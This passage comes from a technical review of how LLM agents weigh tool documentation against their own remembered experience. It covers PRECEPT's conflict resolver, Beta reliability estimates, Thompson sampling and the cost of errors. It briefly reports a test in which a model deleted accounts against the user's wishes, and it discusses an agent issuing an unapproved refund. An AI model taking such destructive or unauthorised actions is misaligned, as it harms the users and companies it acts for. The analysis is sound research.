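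They also found that artificial errors can make a detector look much better than it is. An earlier detector, C4RLLaMA, had a precision of 83% on a test set that paired old documentation with newer code, but 8% on Java functions with their actual documentation. PRECEPT's planted documents are artificial too, so the number of conflicts they cause is weak evidence of how many alarms would be correct on a real manual.

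## Rules for choosing a winner and the errors they risk

After a detector reports a conflict, the simplest resolvers apply one fixed rule, such as always following the manual. Each rule works in some situations and fails in others, so the developer's choice of rule determines which mistakes the agent will make.

### Always following the same source

A rule that always favours one source, whether the documentation or the agent's own experience, fails whenever that source is wrong. If both are wrong, favouring either one fails.

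In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested all these cases for conflicts between a model's memory and a tool. They asked small, older models 542 factual questions without a tool, then repeated each question with a tool result they had deliberately made right or wrong. When only the tool was right, the four instruction-tuned models followed it 86–93% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, they kept it 7–17% of the time. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer 78–86% of the time. The models came close to following a fixed rule that the tool wins, which would score well on a test where the tool is always right.

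Training a model to resist wrong tool results can also make it ignore correct ones. After such training, Mistral-7B kept its correct answers 53% of the time when the tool was wrong, up from 11%, but followed correct tools only 58% of the time, down from 86%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17% to 32% on the first measure with almost no loss on the second, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Following the documentation over experience makes sense if somebody keeps the documentation correct and complete. Xu and colleagues added to the final request an instruction to check the documentation before writing. Among agents with out-of-date experience, success rose from 46% to 99% when the documentation was complete. When it left out the meaning of a number, success rose only from 23% to 25%, because the agents found no answer to follow. Following the documentation would also have failed with every document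 Shahmansoori planted, since all of them were wrong.

Choosing experience over documentation makes sense if the tool hasn't changed and the agent understood what it saw. In the 20 runs with planted documents, PRECEPT chose experience in every conflict. It was right each time, but a simple rule of always choosing experience would have been right each time too.

After a change, that program would repeat the old call. Agents in *Experience Rot* did this more often the more tasks they had already completed. PRECEPT had the same problem when Shahmansoori changed which port was correct for each combination of shipping problems. Its first attempt succeeded in 28% of tasks, about the same as guessing among the four ports, compared with 88.5% in a similar test without a change. Two comparison agents that store their lessons as text succeeded in 40% and 36% of tasks after the change, but the results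 varied too much between runs to rank the three agents.

A fixed ranking can also apply to different kinds of experience. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a system in which a team's shared memory outranks an individual agent's when the two conflict. A shared record may have had more scrutiny, but if one agent is the first to discover that a tool has changed, the team's outdated note can override that agent's correct one.

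### Following the newer source

A recency rule relies on later information describing a later state of the tool. Some systems apply it gradually. In *FadeMem* (2026), a newer memory that contradicts an older one multiplies the older one's strength by

exp(−ρd)

where ρ sets how strongly the system suppresses old memories, and d is the age difference divided by a set number of days, up to a maximum of 1. A memory that is only slightly older than its rival therefore loses little strength.

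Choosing the latest statement works well when that statement is correct by design. One part of MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests, gives an agent a numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and instructs it to use the newest. According to *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026), a simple program that keeps the last entry on each subject can answer the test's questions wherever the newest fact matches the answer key. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can judge which source to trust.

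Keeping only the latest value works much less well when the agent has to infer the new fact from its own results than when it is told the fact directly. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *TEPA*. On a short version of the MemoryAgentBench test, a memory that replaced each old value with the latest one gave the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 58% for a memory that kept everything. In another test, a program had to choose a tool for each task, using a memory that recorded only successful choices. The correct choice then changed without notice. The old choice kept failing, but it stayed in memory because no newer success replaced it. The program succeeded in 21% of tasks, compared with 31% without any memory. Because it was a simple deterministic program and not a language model, the result isolates the effect of the memory rule but doesn't show how a model would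 handle the same record.

A silent failure can make the wrong source the newest. Suppose the priority scale has reversed and the provider has corrected the manual. The agent sends 4 as before, gets the usual success message, and saves a new note that 4 works, which is now dated later than the manual. A recency rule should therefore use the date the agent last confirmed the stored result, not the date it wrote the note. A manual's date can also mislead, since an editor may have fixed a typo without checking the rest of the page.

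PRECEPT's version counts a document as stale once it is more than 30 days old. But a manual can stay correct for years, and the cut-off can discount the newer source. If the agent last used a tool 60 days ago and the provider changed both the tool and its manual 40 days ago, PRECEPT would count the manual as stale even though it is newer than the agent's experience. *CALM* (2026), a memory system, counts a record as stale only when another record contradicts it, regardless of its age.

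### Counting observations

A rule that favours the source with more observations works for a stable tool that occasionally fails at random, because a large count outweighs a few flukes. In PRECEPT, three observations are enough to use this rule. The count is meaningful only if the observations are independent and describe the same version of the tool.

Suppose the agent has sent the value 4 on 40 occasions to set the highest priority, and confirmed the result each time. The service then reverses its scale, and the provider corrects one sentence in the manual. All 40 observations are true, but they describe a version that no longer exists. Under a simple majority rule, the old value still wins by 40 to 1, and the agent would need to see 40 contrary outcomes before it switched. If it doesn't read back its writes, it will never see them, and it will count each silent failure as another success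 for the old value.

An average has the same weakness. TEPA, the memory system that Zhou and colleagues built, estimates whether a record still holds as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of outcomes that supported it and f the number that contradicted it. The system withdraws the record when the estimate falls below 0.3. After 40 supporting outcomes, that would take 95 contradicting ones. TEPA therefore needs its other test, which looks only at recent outcomes and withdraws a record if fewer than 34% of them were successes. If it looks at the last three outcomes, two failures are enough. With both tests, the system succeeded in 95% of tasks after the change, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts. When Zhou and colleagues made it look further back, it adapted more slowly.

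Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, normally use only the latest outcome for each fact, because older outcomes are more likely to predate a change. They also don't count every success in a record's favour. For each task they calculate

d = u_mem − u_0

where u_mem is how well the agent does with the memory and u_0 how well it does without it. If a task would have succeeded anyway, d is zero and the success says nothing about the memory.

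Another question is whether outcomes for one fact should affect trust in others. If a user moves to another city, the stored address and commute probably go out of date together. If only the user's allergy changes, the other facts remain accurate. Pooling all outcomes helps when facts change together, but it leads the agent to misjudge exceptions. For example, if nine fields of a tool work as before and one has changed, the pooled record supports trusting the outdated note about the changed field.

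RegimeCouncil relies on each fact's own latest outcome unless pooled outcomes have recently given better results. It beat the better of the two fixed approaches in all 30 test settings. Where the two approaches disagreed, the gain was 5 to 7 percentage points. However, the method needs feedback that shows whether the memory helped or did harm, which it doesn't get when a silent failure returns a success message.

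### Discarding outlying observations

Relying on the latest outcome makes an agent sensitive to flukes, such as a timeout or a misread reply. An outlier rule protects against these by discarding any outcome that differs sharply from the rest, but it also discards the first outcome after a change.

Suppose the manual gives 4 as the highest priority and 40 earlier outcomes match it. The service then reverses its scale, but nobody updates the manual. The agent sends 4, reads the task back and sees "Low". A rule that discards outliers would reject this result, even though it is the only evidence of the change.

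Statisticians face the same problem when they look for lasting changes in a series of measurements. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) uses the example of a probe that measures rock as it descends a borehole. The readings shift when the probe enters a new layer, but they also drop briefly when it malfunctions. The paper's method divides the readings into segments, each with its own level. Each reading adds to a total according to its distance from that level, up to a maximum L, and every extra segment adds a penalty β. The method chooses the division with the lowest total.

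Giving m unusual readings their own segment can save at most mL, so it is worthwhile only if

m > β / L

The method therefore treats any shorter run as outliers, even if it comes from a real but thin layer. With β = 3L, an agent using this method would dismiss the first three outcomes after a change and recognise the change no earlier than the fourth. A smaller β would shorten the delay, but the agent would mistake more flukes for changes.

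Unlike the probe, an agent can repeat the call on something unimportant. It should therefore keep the odd result, mark it as unexplained, and test it before the next task that matters.

### PRECEPT's order of strategies

PRECEPT's resolver chooses automatically among four strategies, which Shahmansoori lists in this order:

| Strategy | When it applies | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside outlying experience | One item of experience differs from the rest | The tool has just changed |
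| Prefer recent information | The document is over 30 days old | The document is old but still correct |
| Prefer the stronger evidence | There are at least three observations | Most observations predate a change |
| Compare estimated reliability | By default | The estimates come from different conditions |

The order of the resolver's checks matters after a change. In the example with 40 old successes and a newly corrected manual, no experience stands out and the manual is recent, so the resolver would count observations and choose the old value. If the provider had corrected the manual 31 days ago, the resolver would still choose the old value, but because of the manual's age. If nobody had corrected the manual, the resolver could discard the first contrary outcome, and the agent would then depend on PRECEPT's separate mechanism for deleting rules that fail.

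Shahmansoori's tests of conflicts between documents and experience don't show how often such errors occur, because the documents were always wrong and the correct solutions didn't change during a run.

### Choosing by the cost of each error

All these rules are meant to pick the source that is more likely to be right. That is the best policy only if wrongly trusting the documentation does as much harm as wrongly trusting experience. The harm is equal in the priority example, since an urgent task ends up at the bottom of the list either way, but often one error does more harm than the other.

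Suppose a clean-up command deletes attachments according to its manual, but the agent has noted that attachments survived its earlier clean-ups. An agent that follows the manual makes a backup first, which wastes effort if the manual is wrong. An agent that follows its experience skips the backup, and the user loses the attachments if that experience is wrong. Relative to following the right source, the wasted effort is a loss of 1 and the missing attachments are a loss of 20.

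Let p be the probability that the experience is right, and assume that exactly one source is right. With C_D as the cost of following a wrong document and C_E as the cost of following wrong experience, the expected losses are

following the document: p × C_D

following experience: (1 − p) × C_E

If p is 0.8, following the document has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and following experience has one of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The agent should make the backup, although the manual is probably wrong. In general, it should follow the document whenever

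p < C_E / (C_D + C_E)

Here the threshold is 20/21, so the agent must be more than about 95% sure of its experience before skipping the backup. If the severities of the two errors were swapped, it should follow its experience even with only a 5% chance that the experience was right.

The agent could also check which source is right, for example by running the command on a test project. A check that always gives the right answer beats both choices if it costs less than 0.8. If the check gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the remaining expected loss is

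0.05 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.24

so the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.56. One check can also serve several tasks. If the agent expects ten clean-ups before the tool next changes, a perfect check is worth up to 8.

Asking the user is another kind of check, but it delays the task and interrupts the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts it as an error when an agent silently picks one of two contradictory sources. The agent has to report the contradiction and, if the task involves an action, hold back the disputed step. Two people who judged 100 conflicts for Varlamov and colleagues also generally preferred answers that mentioned the disagreement. But an agent that stops to ask about every conflict interrupts the user even when both errors would be trivial.

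PRECEPT's default strategy multiplies each source's estimated reliability by its confidence and compares the results, without accounting for how much harm an error could do. If both sources have equal confidence, and reliability is 0.8 for experience and 0.2 for the manual, the agent would follow experience and skip the backup.

### Why uneventful experience says little about rare harm

The agent might become more confident after 30 clean-ups in which no attachments disappeared. But the command might delete attachments only in certain projects, and the agent may not have run it in one of those yet.

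If each clean-up does harm with probability h, the probability that n clean-ups in a row do none is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this probability falls to 5%:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

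| Trials without harm | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

After 30 uneventful clean-ups, the agent still can't rule out that almost one in ten destroys attachments. With the values above, skipping the backup is the better choice only if the risk is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the agent needs about 63 uneventful clean-ups to bring the upper bound on the risk that low. If the loss of attachments were weighted at 1,000 instead of 20, the agent would need about 3,000 clean-ups. As the row for three trials shows, PRECEPT's threshold of three observations can establish little about harm.

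The actual risk may be far lower than the bound. An agent with other evidence, such as the command's source code, may need fewer trials. But an agent relying on experience alone can't establish that the risk is below the bound without running more trials.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, the calculation requires independent trials with a constant probability. Thirty clean-ups of nearly identical projects meet this condition poorly because they mostly test the same case. Clean-ups from before a change to the command are weak evidence about the new version. If the agent never checked the attachments afterwards, it has no evidence, however many success messages it received.

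### Rules that a successful call can't refute

The comparison of each error's consequences applies to documents that describe how a tool works. A rule about what the agent may do needs different treatment, because the outcome of an action usually isn't evidence against the rule.

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. An agent issues a refund of $600 without approval, and the payment service accepts it. How much this says about whether the rule still applies depends on the ratio

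P(success | the rule applies) / P(success | the company has withdrawn the rule)

If the payment service doesn't enforce the rule, the call succeeds in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence. A hundred such refunds would be no evidence either, and each could violate the rule. If the service normally blocks 90% of unapproved refunds, the ratio is 0.1, and a success suggests that something has changed. The company may have withdrawn the rule, or the block may have broken, so the agent should ask someone with authority over refunds.

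The immediate outcome also doesn't show most of the harm from breaking such a rule, because an auditor may not find the refund until months later. An agent that learns from immediate results would record each violation as a success.

Using the same order of precedence for facts and permissions is dangerous. In Pandey's tests, an instruction to give written skills absolute precedence led one model to delete accounts against the user's wishes. Pandey suggests that without this instruction, the two Llama models let the user decide the style of a reply but followed policy on how to carry out a task. A developer could make such a division explicit by stating who decides each type of question.

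When combining learned rules, PRECEPT ranks them by subject, with safety first, then compliance, then preferences such as speed and cost. This gives the right answer only if the ranking matches the task's real priorities, and it can't settle a factual question such as which end of a scale is the highest.

### Keeping both statements

Sometimes the resolver doesn't have to choose a winner. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a new state that replaces an old one, a correction of something that was never true, and statements that hold in different contexts, and warns against applying a newest-wins rule to all three. In the priority example, they lead to different records:

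| What happened | Old statement | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| The service reversed its scale on 1 June | "4 was the highest until 1 June" | "1 is the highest from 1 June" |
| The agent misread a reply | "4 is the highest", marked as false | "1 is the highest" |
| Two interfaces use different scales | "4 is the highest in the sync interface" | "1 is the highest in the application" |

When a new record strongly conflicts with an old one, the system in *CALM* gives the old record an end date, adds a pointer to its replacement, and caps its validity score at 0.15 out of 1. TEPA moves withdrawn records to an archive, so if the service returns to its old scale, it can restore the old record instead of learning it again.

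Keeping two conflicting statements in active memory without the conditions under which each applies can be worse than having no memory. In a test of changing user preferences, Zhou and colleagues found that after the preferences reversed, agents that kept every statement active succeeded in 14% of tasks, compared with 84% for agents with no memory. *Memanto* (2026) describes a safer temporary solution. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the agent can replace the old one, retain it, or keep both and flag them for a person to review.

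A condition is useful only if the agent can check it before the call. The agent knows which interface it is using, but it may not know which version of the service is running. In that case, it still has to choose by comparing the consequences of each option.

An agent can also reconcile almost any two statements by inventing a condition. If 4 worked on Monday and 1 worked on Tuesday, it could record that the scale depends on the weekday. Before relying on a condition, the agent should use it to predict a new result and test that prediction. For example, if the agent thinks the scale depends on the interface, it could send 4 through one interface and 1 through the other, and check that both tasks show as "Highest".

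Each added condition also leaves less evidence for each case. If the agent divides 40 successful calls evenly between two interfaces and four versions, it has five for each combination. By the exact formula, five successes can't rule out a failure rate of 45%.

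## Learning how far to trust each source

An agent with a fixed rule treats a manual that has been wrong ten times the same as one that has never been wrong. PRECEPT's default strategy instead estimates each source's reliability, the probability that it is right when consulted, and revises the estimate after each conflict. How well this works depends on what PRECEPT accepts as evidence that a source was right.

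### Reliability as a Beta distribution

A success rate doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A source that was right in 3 of 4 cases has the same rate as one that was right in 30 of 40, but the agent should be much surer of the rate based on 40 cases. A Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), captures this difference. It gives every possible reliability r between 0 and 1 a probability density proportional to

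r^(α − 1) × (1 − r)^(β − 1)

Its mean and variance are

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

A program updates the distribution by adding 1 to α when the source was right and 1 to β when it was wrong. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because a source with reliability r is right with probability r and wrong with probability 1 − r.

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every reliability is equally likely. After 3 right answers out of 4, the posterior is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. After 30 out of 40, it is Beta(31, 11), with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

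PRECEPT starts with a Beta(5, 5) prior for the reliability of documents and a Beta(5, 3) prior for that of experience, with means of 0.50 and 0.625. Shahmansoori argues that an agent's own outcomes deserve more trust from the start because documents are unverified and must first be shown to be reliable. These priors are assumptions. Compared with Beta(1, 1), Beta(5, 5) is equivalent to having already seen the documents be right four times and wrong four times. The documents would need four correct outcomes in a row to overtake the starting estimate for experience.

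### Thompson sampling

If the agent always followed the source with the higher mean, it might never test the other one. Thompson sampling avoids this by adding chance to the decision:

1. The program draws a random reliability from each source's distribution.
2. The agent follows the source with the higher draw.
3. The program updates the distributions according to what happened.

If PRECEPT draws 0.58 from the distribution for experience and 0.63 from the one for documents, the agent follows the document, even though experience has the higher mean. With PRECEPT's starting values, experience gets the higher number in about 71% of first draws. As outcomes accumulate, the distributions become narrower, and the source with the better record gets the higher number nearly every time.

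Shahmansoori cites a mathematical limit on this method's regret, which is its total loss compared with always choosing the better option. If the reliabilities stay constant, the expected regret over T decisions grows no faster than a multiple of √(T log T), so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Shahmansoori applies this guarantee only to periods in which nothing changes, and it requires feedback on whether the chosen option was good.

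Random choices can cause harm in real tasks. In the clean-up example, a random choice could lead the agent to skip the backup and lose the user's attachments.

### Two descriptions of the update

Shahmansoori describes PRECEPT's update in two ways. In the definition of the estimates, a correct outcome adds 1 to a source's α and an incorrect one adds 1 to its β. In the description of the resolver, winning a conflict adds 1 to a source's α and losing one adds 1 to its β.

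These rules can give opposite results. The estimate measures how often the source was right under the outcome rule, but how often the resolver chose the source under the winner rule. Because the resolver bases its choices partly on that same estimate, a source can build up a good record under the winner rule without ever being right.

If experience wins n conflicts in a row under the winner rule, the estimates become

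experience: (5 + n) / (8 + n)

documents: 5 / (10 + n)

For the 73 to 472 conflicts in each run with planted documents, all of which experience won, this gives:

| Conflicts won by experience | Estimate for experience | Estimate for documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 73 | 0.963 | 0.060 |
| 472 | 0.994 | 0.010 |

These are the values Shahmansoori reports, 0.96 to 0.99 for experience and 0.06 to 0.01 for documents. Shahmansoori takes them as confirmation that the estimates converge as the theory predicts, but counting each source's wins produces the same numbers. Because the planted documents were always wrong, the outcome rule would also have raised the estimate for experience and lowered the one for documents after every conflict, so the experiment can't distinguish the two rules.

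The estimates don't simply count the outcomes of the agent's actions. Successes outside a conflict had no effect: in the 20 runs without planted documents, the estimates stayed at exactly 0.500 and 0.625, although the agent completed most of its tasks. The detector's repeated reports of the same disagreement must each have counted, because an estimate of 0.01 for documents requires more than 300 updates and no run allowed more than 120 attempts. Counting the repeats made the estimates look more certain than the evidence justified.

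Thompson sampling probably didn't decide these conflicts either. If it had, documents would have had a 29% chance of winning the first conflict in each run, and experience would have had about a 0.1% chance (0.714²⁰) of winning it in all 20 runs. Comparing the means would explain the result better. The default strategy also uses confidence, and Shahmansoori lists initial confidences of 0.9 for documents and 0.8 for experience. If the resolver used those values, documents scored 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the first comparison and experience scored 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50. Experience would have won, and every later update would have widened the gap.

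### When the document is right

Suppose the task service has reversed its priority scale and the provider has corrected the manual, so the agent's notes are out of date. The table shows how the estimates change under each rule if the agent follows its own experience in every conflict. For the outcome rule, we assume that the agent learns the true result each time and that exactly one source is right.

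| Conflicts so far | Winner rule: experience / documents | Outcome rule: experience / documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.77 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.83 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.75 |

Under the outcome rule, the documents have the higher mean after two conflicts. Under the winner rule, the agent becomes more confident in its outdated notes each time it acts on them, so a resolver that compares the means will never choose the documents.

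Thompson sampling only partly solves this. Under the winner rule, the chance that experience wins the next draw rises from 71% to 84% after one win, 92% after two and 99% after five. Multiplying these probabilities across all later conflicts gives about a 52% chance that the agent never follows the correct manual. The guarantee on regret doesn't apply here, because winning a conflict isn't evidence that the choice was good.

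The error can also go the other way. If the manual is wrong but happens to win the first few draws, the winner rule will strengthen it, because the result depends on which source gets ahead early.

When failures are silent, the trust estimates develop the same way under the outcome rule, unless the agent reads back what it wrote before updating them. Because both sources can be wrong, a cautious program would also lower the estimate only for the source the agent followed, and raise the estimate for the other only when a test confirms it.

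### The test domains and the other agents

Shahmansoori's shipping tests offer the agent four ports, and the software tests offer 15 services to connect to. A third set of tests, on flight booking, has 20 options but wasn't part of the experiment with planted documents.

A hash function determines the correct answer for each combination of conditions. The same input always gives the same output, but the output looks arbitrary, so an agent can't infer the right port from a code such as ASIA. The error messages are also vague, and the agent can find the answer only by trying the options and remembering what worked for that exact combination.

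These tests favour PRECEPT, which looks up exact combinations, over agents that generalise from similar cases. Shahmansoori acknowledges that such agents may do better where the conditions and solutions are related in meaning. Ordinary documentation is closer to that situation, because a careful reader can often judge whether a sentence in a manual makes sense, while nobody could judge a recommendation in these tests without trying it.

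In the software tests, the agent's experience also had to overcome what the language model had learned in training. Shahmansoori describes "salesforce-backup" and "hubspot-v2" as correct answers and the familiar names "salesforce" and "hubspot" as wrong. (In another example, PayPal is a correct answer, so the description isn't fully consistent.) The model often chose the familiar name despite the agent's experience, in some runs even after its reasoning had identified the right variant.

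Shahmansoori compared PRECEPT with improved versions of two earlier methods, Reflexion and ExpeL. A Reflexion agent writes down what went wrong after a failure and reads these notes in later attempts. ExpeL derives general lessons from past attempts. Both methods store their lessons as text that the model has to interpret. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and Shahmansoori ran each test with ten random seeds.

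In the main comparison, PRECEPT's first attempt succeeded in 80.0% of software tasks, 94.1% of booking tasks and 95.0% of shipping tasks. Reflexion reached 36.7%, 51.8% and 57.5%, and ExpeL reached 43.3%, 90.0% and 90.0%. PRECEPT's advantage over ExpeL was statistically significant only in the software tasks.

### The effect of planted documents

Shahmansoori then ran all three agents with and without the wrong documents. PRECEPT's first-try success rate fell from 85% to 80% in the software tests and from 97.5% to 92.5% in the shipping tests. Its success rate after up to four retries fell from 88.3% to 81.7% in the software tests but rose from 97.5% to 100% in the shipping tests.

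The numbers of tasks behind these percentages are small. Each run tested every combination once, so ten runs gave 60 software tasks and 40 shipping tasks per condition:

| Tests | Agent | Solved at first try, without → with planted documents | Solved eventually, without → with planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 60 tasks | PRECEPT | 51 → 48 | 53 → 49 |
| Software, 60 tasks | Reflexion | 23 → 23 | 29 → 26 |
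| Software, 60 tasks | ExpeL | 30 → 28 | 30 → 29 |
| Shipping, 40 tasks | PRECEPT | 39 → 37 | 39 → 40 |
| Shipping, 40 tasks | Reflexion | 23 → 24 | 35 → 34 |
| Shipping, 40 tasks | ExpeL | 34 → 34 | 39 → 38 |

With the planted documents, PRECEPT had three fewer first-try successes in one domain and two fewer in the other. In the software tests, the 95% confidence intervals are about plus or minus nine percentage points, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. In the shipping tests, eventual success improved by one task.

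PRECEPT solved many more software tasks than the other agents in both conditions. But it had the same advantage when there were no documents to conflict with its experience, so its exact rules probably account for most of the difference.

Shahmansoori credits the conflict resolver with PRECEPT's recovery after a failed first attempt. In this explanation, the agent follows a planted document and fails, the failure lowers the estimated reliability of documents, and the agent then turns to experience. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the resolver never chose documents over experience in a conflict. The planted text may have influenced the language model even though the resolver had chosen experience, or the agent may have had no relevant experience yet. Shahmansoori did not test either possibility.

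The recovery in the shipping tests also has a simpler explanation. There are only four ports, the agent has five attempts, and PRECEPT doesn't retry an option that has failed. An agent that tried each port in turn would find the right one by the fourth attempt without estimating any source's reliability. In the software tests, which have more options, retrying succeeded on only one of the 12 tasks that PRECEPT had failed at first.

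No run gives the agent correct documents and wrong experience, which is when the winner rule would do damage. A later experiment makes PRECEPT's experience wrong, but it tests how the system deletes outdated rules. There is also no run with only the resolver switched off. A more informative test would make the documents right in half of the conflicts, then compare the full resolver with one that always follows experience and one that updates only from verified outcomes.

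### One estimate per source or one per claim

PRECEPT keeps one estimate of reliability for all documents and another for all experience. This suited a test in which every document was wrong, but a real manual usually has a few errors among many correct statements.

Suppose a manual contains 100 statements, five of which are wrong, and the agent's notes are correct. The detector then reports conflicts only about those five. After 50 such conflicts, the estimate for documents falls to 5/60, or about 0.08, although 95% of the manual is right. The low estimate may be a reasonable guide to future conflicts, because the manual has been wrong in every conflict so far. But it would be a bad reason to ignore the manual on a field the agent has no experience with. It would also lower the agent's trust in a statement that the provider had just corrected.

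An estimate for each claim avoids this, but only if the program can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests this by having a program predict the current value from artificial sequences of contradictory values. When every observation had the same assumed reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 and a rule that kept the latest value scored 73.5. When each observation came with a figure reflecting its source's true reliability, Bayesian updating scored 100 and the latest-value rule 74.3. The Bayesian formula was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the information about reliability. An agent usually has to estimate reliability itself, so it would do less well.

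An agent can learn such estimates from results. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that uses verified feedback on the answers of six language models, acting as advisors, to estimate how reliable each one is. As the researchers gave the advisors more misleading information, both the advisors' accuracy and the estimates fell. But the estimates didn't match the advisors' actual probabilities of being right. An agent could still use them to rank the advisors. They would be less suitable for a decision such as whether to skip a backup, where the agent needs to know whether its experience is at least 95% likely to be right.

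Because there is less evidence about each individual claim, a program could base its initial trust in a new claim on the source's overall record, then update that trust as the claim is tested. For example, if a manual has been right 90% of the time, a new claim could start with a Beta(3.6, 0.4) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90. Two verified failures would lower that claim's mean to 0.60, and five would lower it to 0.40, while the estimates for other claims would barely change.

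When the agent uses several memories at once, a program also has to work out which one helped. *Memory as Belief* (2026) gives each memory a Beta distribution that depends on the current task, and uses Thompson sampling to decide which memories to retrieve. It compares the outcome with all the retrieved memories to the outcome with one left out, and scores that memory 1 if it helped, 0.5 if it made no difference and 0 if it did harm. An outdated note retrieved alongside a correct one would therefore not be credited with a success it didn't cause.

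### Estimates for skills and procedures

Other systems attach reliability estimates to methods of doing a task. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record for each skill, which is a set of written instructions that the system revises over time. The system updates the record only when an external check shows whether the task succeeded. The basic estimate is the same as TEPA's, (1 + S) / (2 + n) for S successes in n tasks. If the first task fails, this gives 1/3, while the raw success rate S/n would be zero. The system also adjusts its estimate for the type of task and other features of a run. It then decides what to do with the skill. For example, it adds an instruction to prevent a kind of failure that has occurred at least twice, and it retires a skill with at least three failures and an estimated success rate below 45%.

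Wu and colleagues worked out when the Beta estimate is more accurate than the raw rate. If the true reliability is θ, the Beta estimate has the lower average squared error when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4)

This holds for reliabilities between about 9% and 91% with one outcome, and the range narrows to about 15–85% with many. Outside this range, when a source is almost always right or almost always wrong, the raw rate is better.

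For good documentation, the raw rate may well be better. Suppose a manual's statements are right 98% of the time. With PRECEPT's starting value of Beta(5, 5), the general version of this calculation gives an average estimate of only 0.66 after five outcomes. The typical error is about 32 percentage points, compared with about six for the raw rate. A developer who knows that a provider maintains its manual carefully should start with a higher estimate.

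The experiments with Bayesian-Agent support Beta estimates less strongly than the headline comparison with raw success rates suggests. On 40 financial tasks, using the system's own agent program, the Bayesian version solved 28 with each of two DeepSeek models, while a version that used raw success rates solved 15 and 18. But the same program solved 25 and 26 without revising its skills, so the Bayesian revisions added three tasks with one model and two with the other. Most of the gap between the two versions arose because the raw-rate version did badly, often stopping before it had produced the required file. With a different agent program, the two versions tied at 21 with one model, and with the other the Bayesian version solved 26 and the raw-rate version 23.

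Wu and colleagues also changed the order of the tasks, and the Bayesian version solved 27 instead of 28. The same outcomes produce the same Beta estimate in any order. Task order can still matter, because an early failure may lead the system to rewrite a skill, which could affect later tasks. Under PRECEPT's winner rule, the order can change the estimates directly, because early wins make later ones more likely. Wu and colleagues consider their method poorly suited to environments that change a lot.

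Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, built MACLA, an agent that divides past tasks into reusable procedures and keeps a Beta distribution for each. Instead of drawing random values, MACLA scores a procedure as

Rel × R × α/(α + β) − Risk × C × β/(α + β) + λH

Rel measures how closely the procedure matches the current situation, and R is the reward for success. Risk is the share of the procedure's past failures that happened in similar situations, and C is the penalty for failing. H increases with the agent's uncertainty about the procedure's reliability, and λ sets the weight of H. The agent uses the procedure with the highest score, or lets the language model work out the step itself if every score is too low.

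Unlike PRECEPT's default strategy, this formula accounts for the harm of an error. Suppose Rel, R and Risk are all 1, C is 20, and a procedure is 95% reliable. Without the uncertainty bonus, its score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the agent might do better not to use it. But Forouzandeh and colleagues set C at 0.5 for every task in their tests, so they didn't examine how the agent behaves when some failures are much worse than others.

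MACLA counts a procedure as successful only if the expected result appears afterwards, which protects it against some silent failures. But when a procedure's preconditions aren't met and the language model chooses the step instead, the published algorithm still adds the outcome to the procedure's record. The procedure could therefore gain credit for a success it didn't contribute to.

The researchers tested MACLA with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on simulated household tasks. Removing the Bayesian selection lowered the success rate from 87.1% to 79.4% in familiar settings and from 90.3% to 81.2% in new ones. PRECEPT's resolver lacks a direct test like this. The MACLA test removed the reliability estimates, the risk term and the uncertainty bonus together, though, so it can't show which of them helped. All the procedures came from experience, and neither MACLA nor Bayesian-Agent had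 to choose between a manual and a conflicting record of what the agent had done.

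## Retiring outdated rules, checking outcomes and correcting documents

Lowering the estimated reliability of a source makes an agent less likely to follow it, but the outdated rule stays in memory, where the agent can still find it. PRECEPT therefore has a second mechanism, rule invalidation, which deletes a learned rule after repeated failures. This works only if the agent checks its results in a way that reveals the failures.

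### Deleting a rule after repeated failures

PRECEPT keeps a count of consecutive failures and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each learned rule. When the agent follows the rule and fails, the count rises by one and the confidence halves. When it succeeds, the count returns to zero and the confidence rises by 0.25, up to a maximum of 1. After two consecutive failures, PRECEPT deletes the rule and saves the deletion, so the rule doesn't return after a restart.

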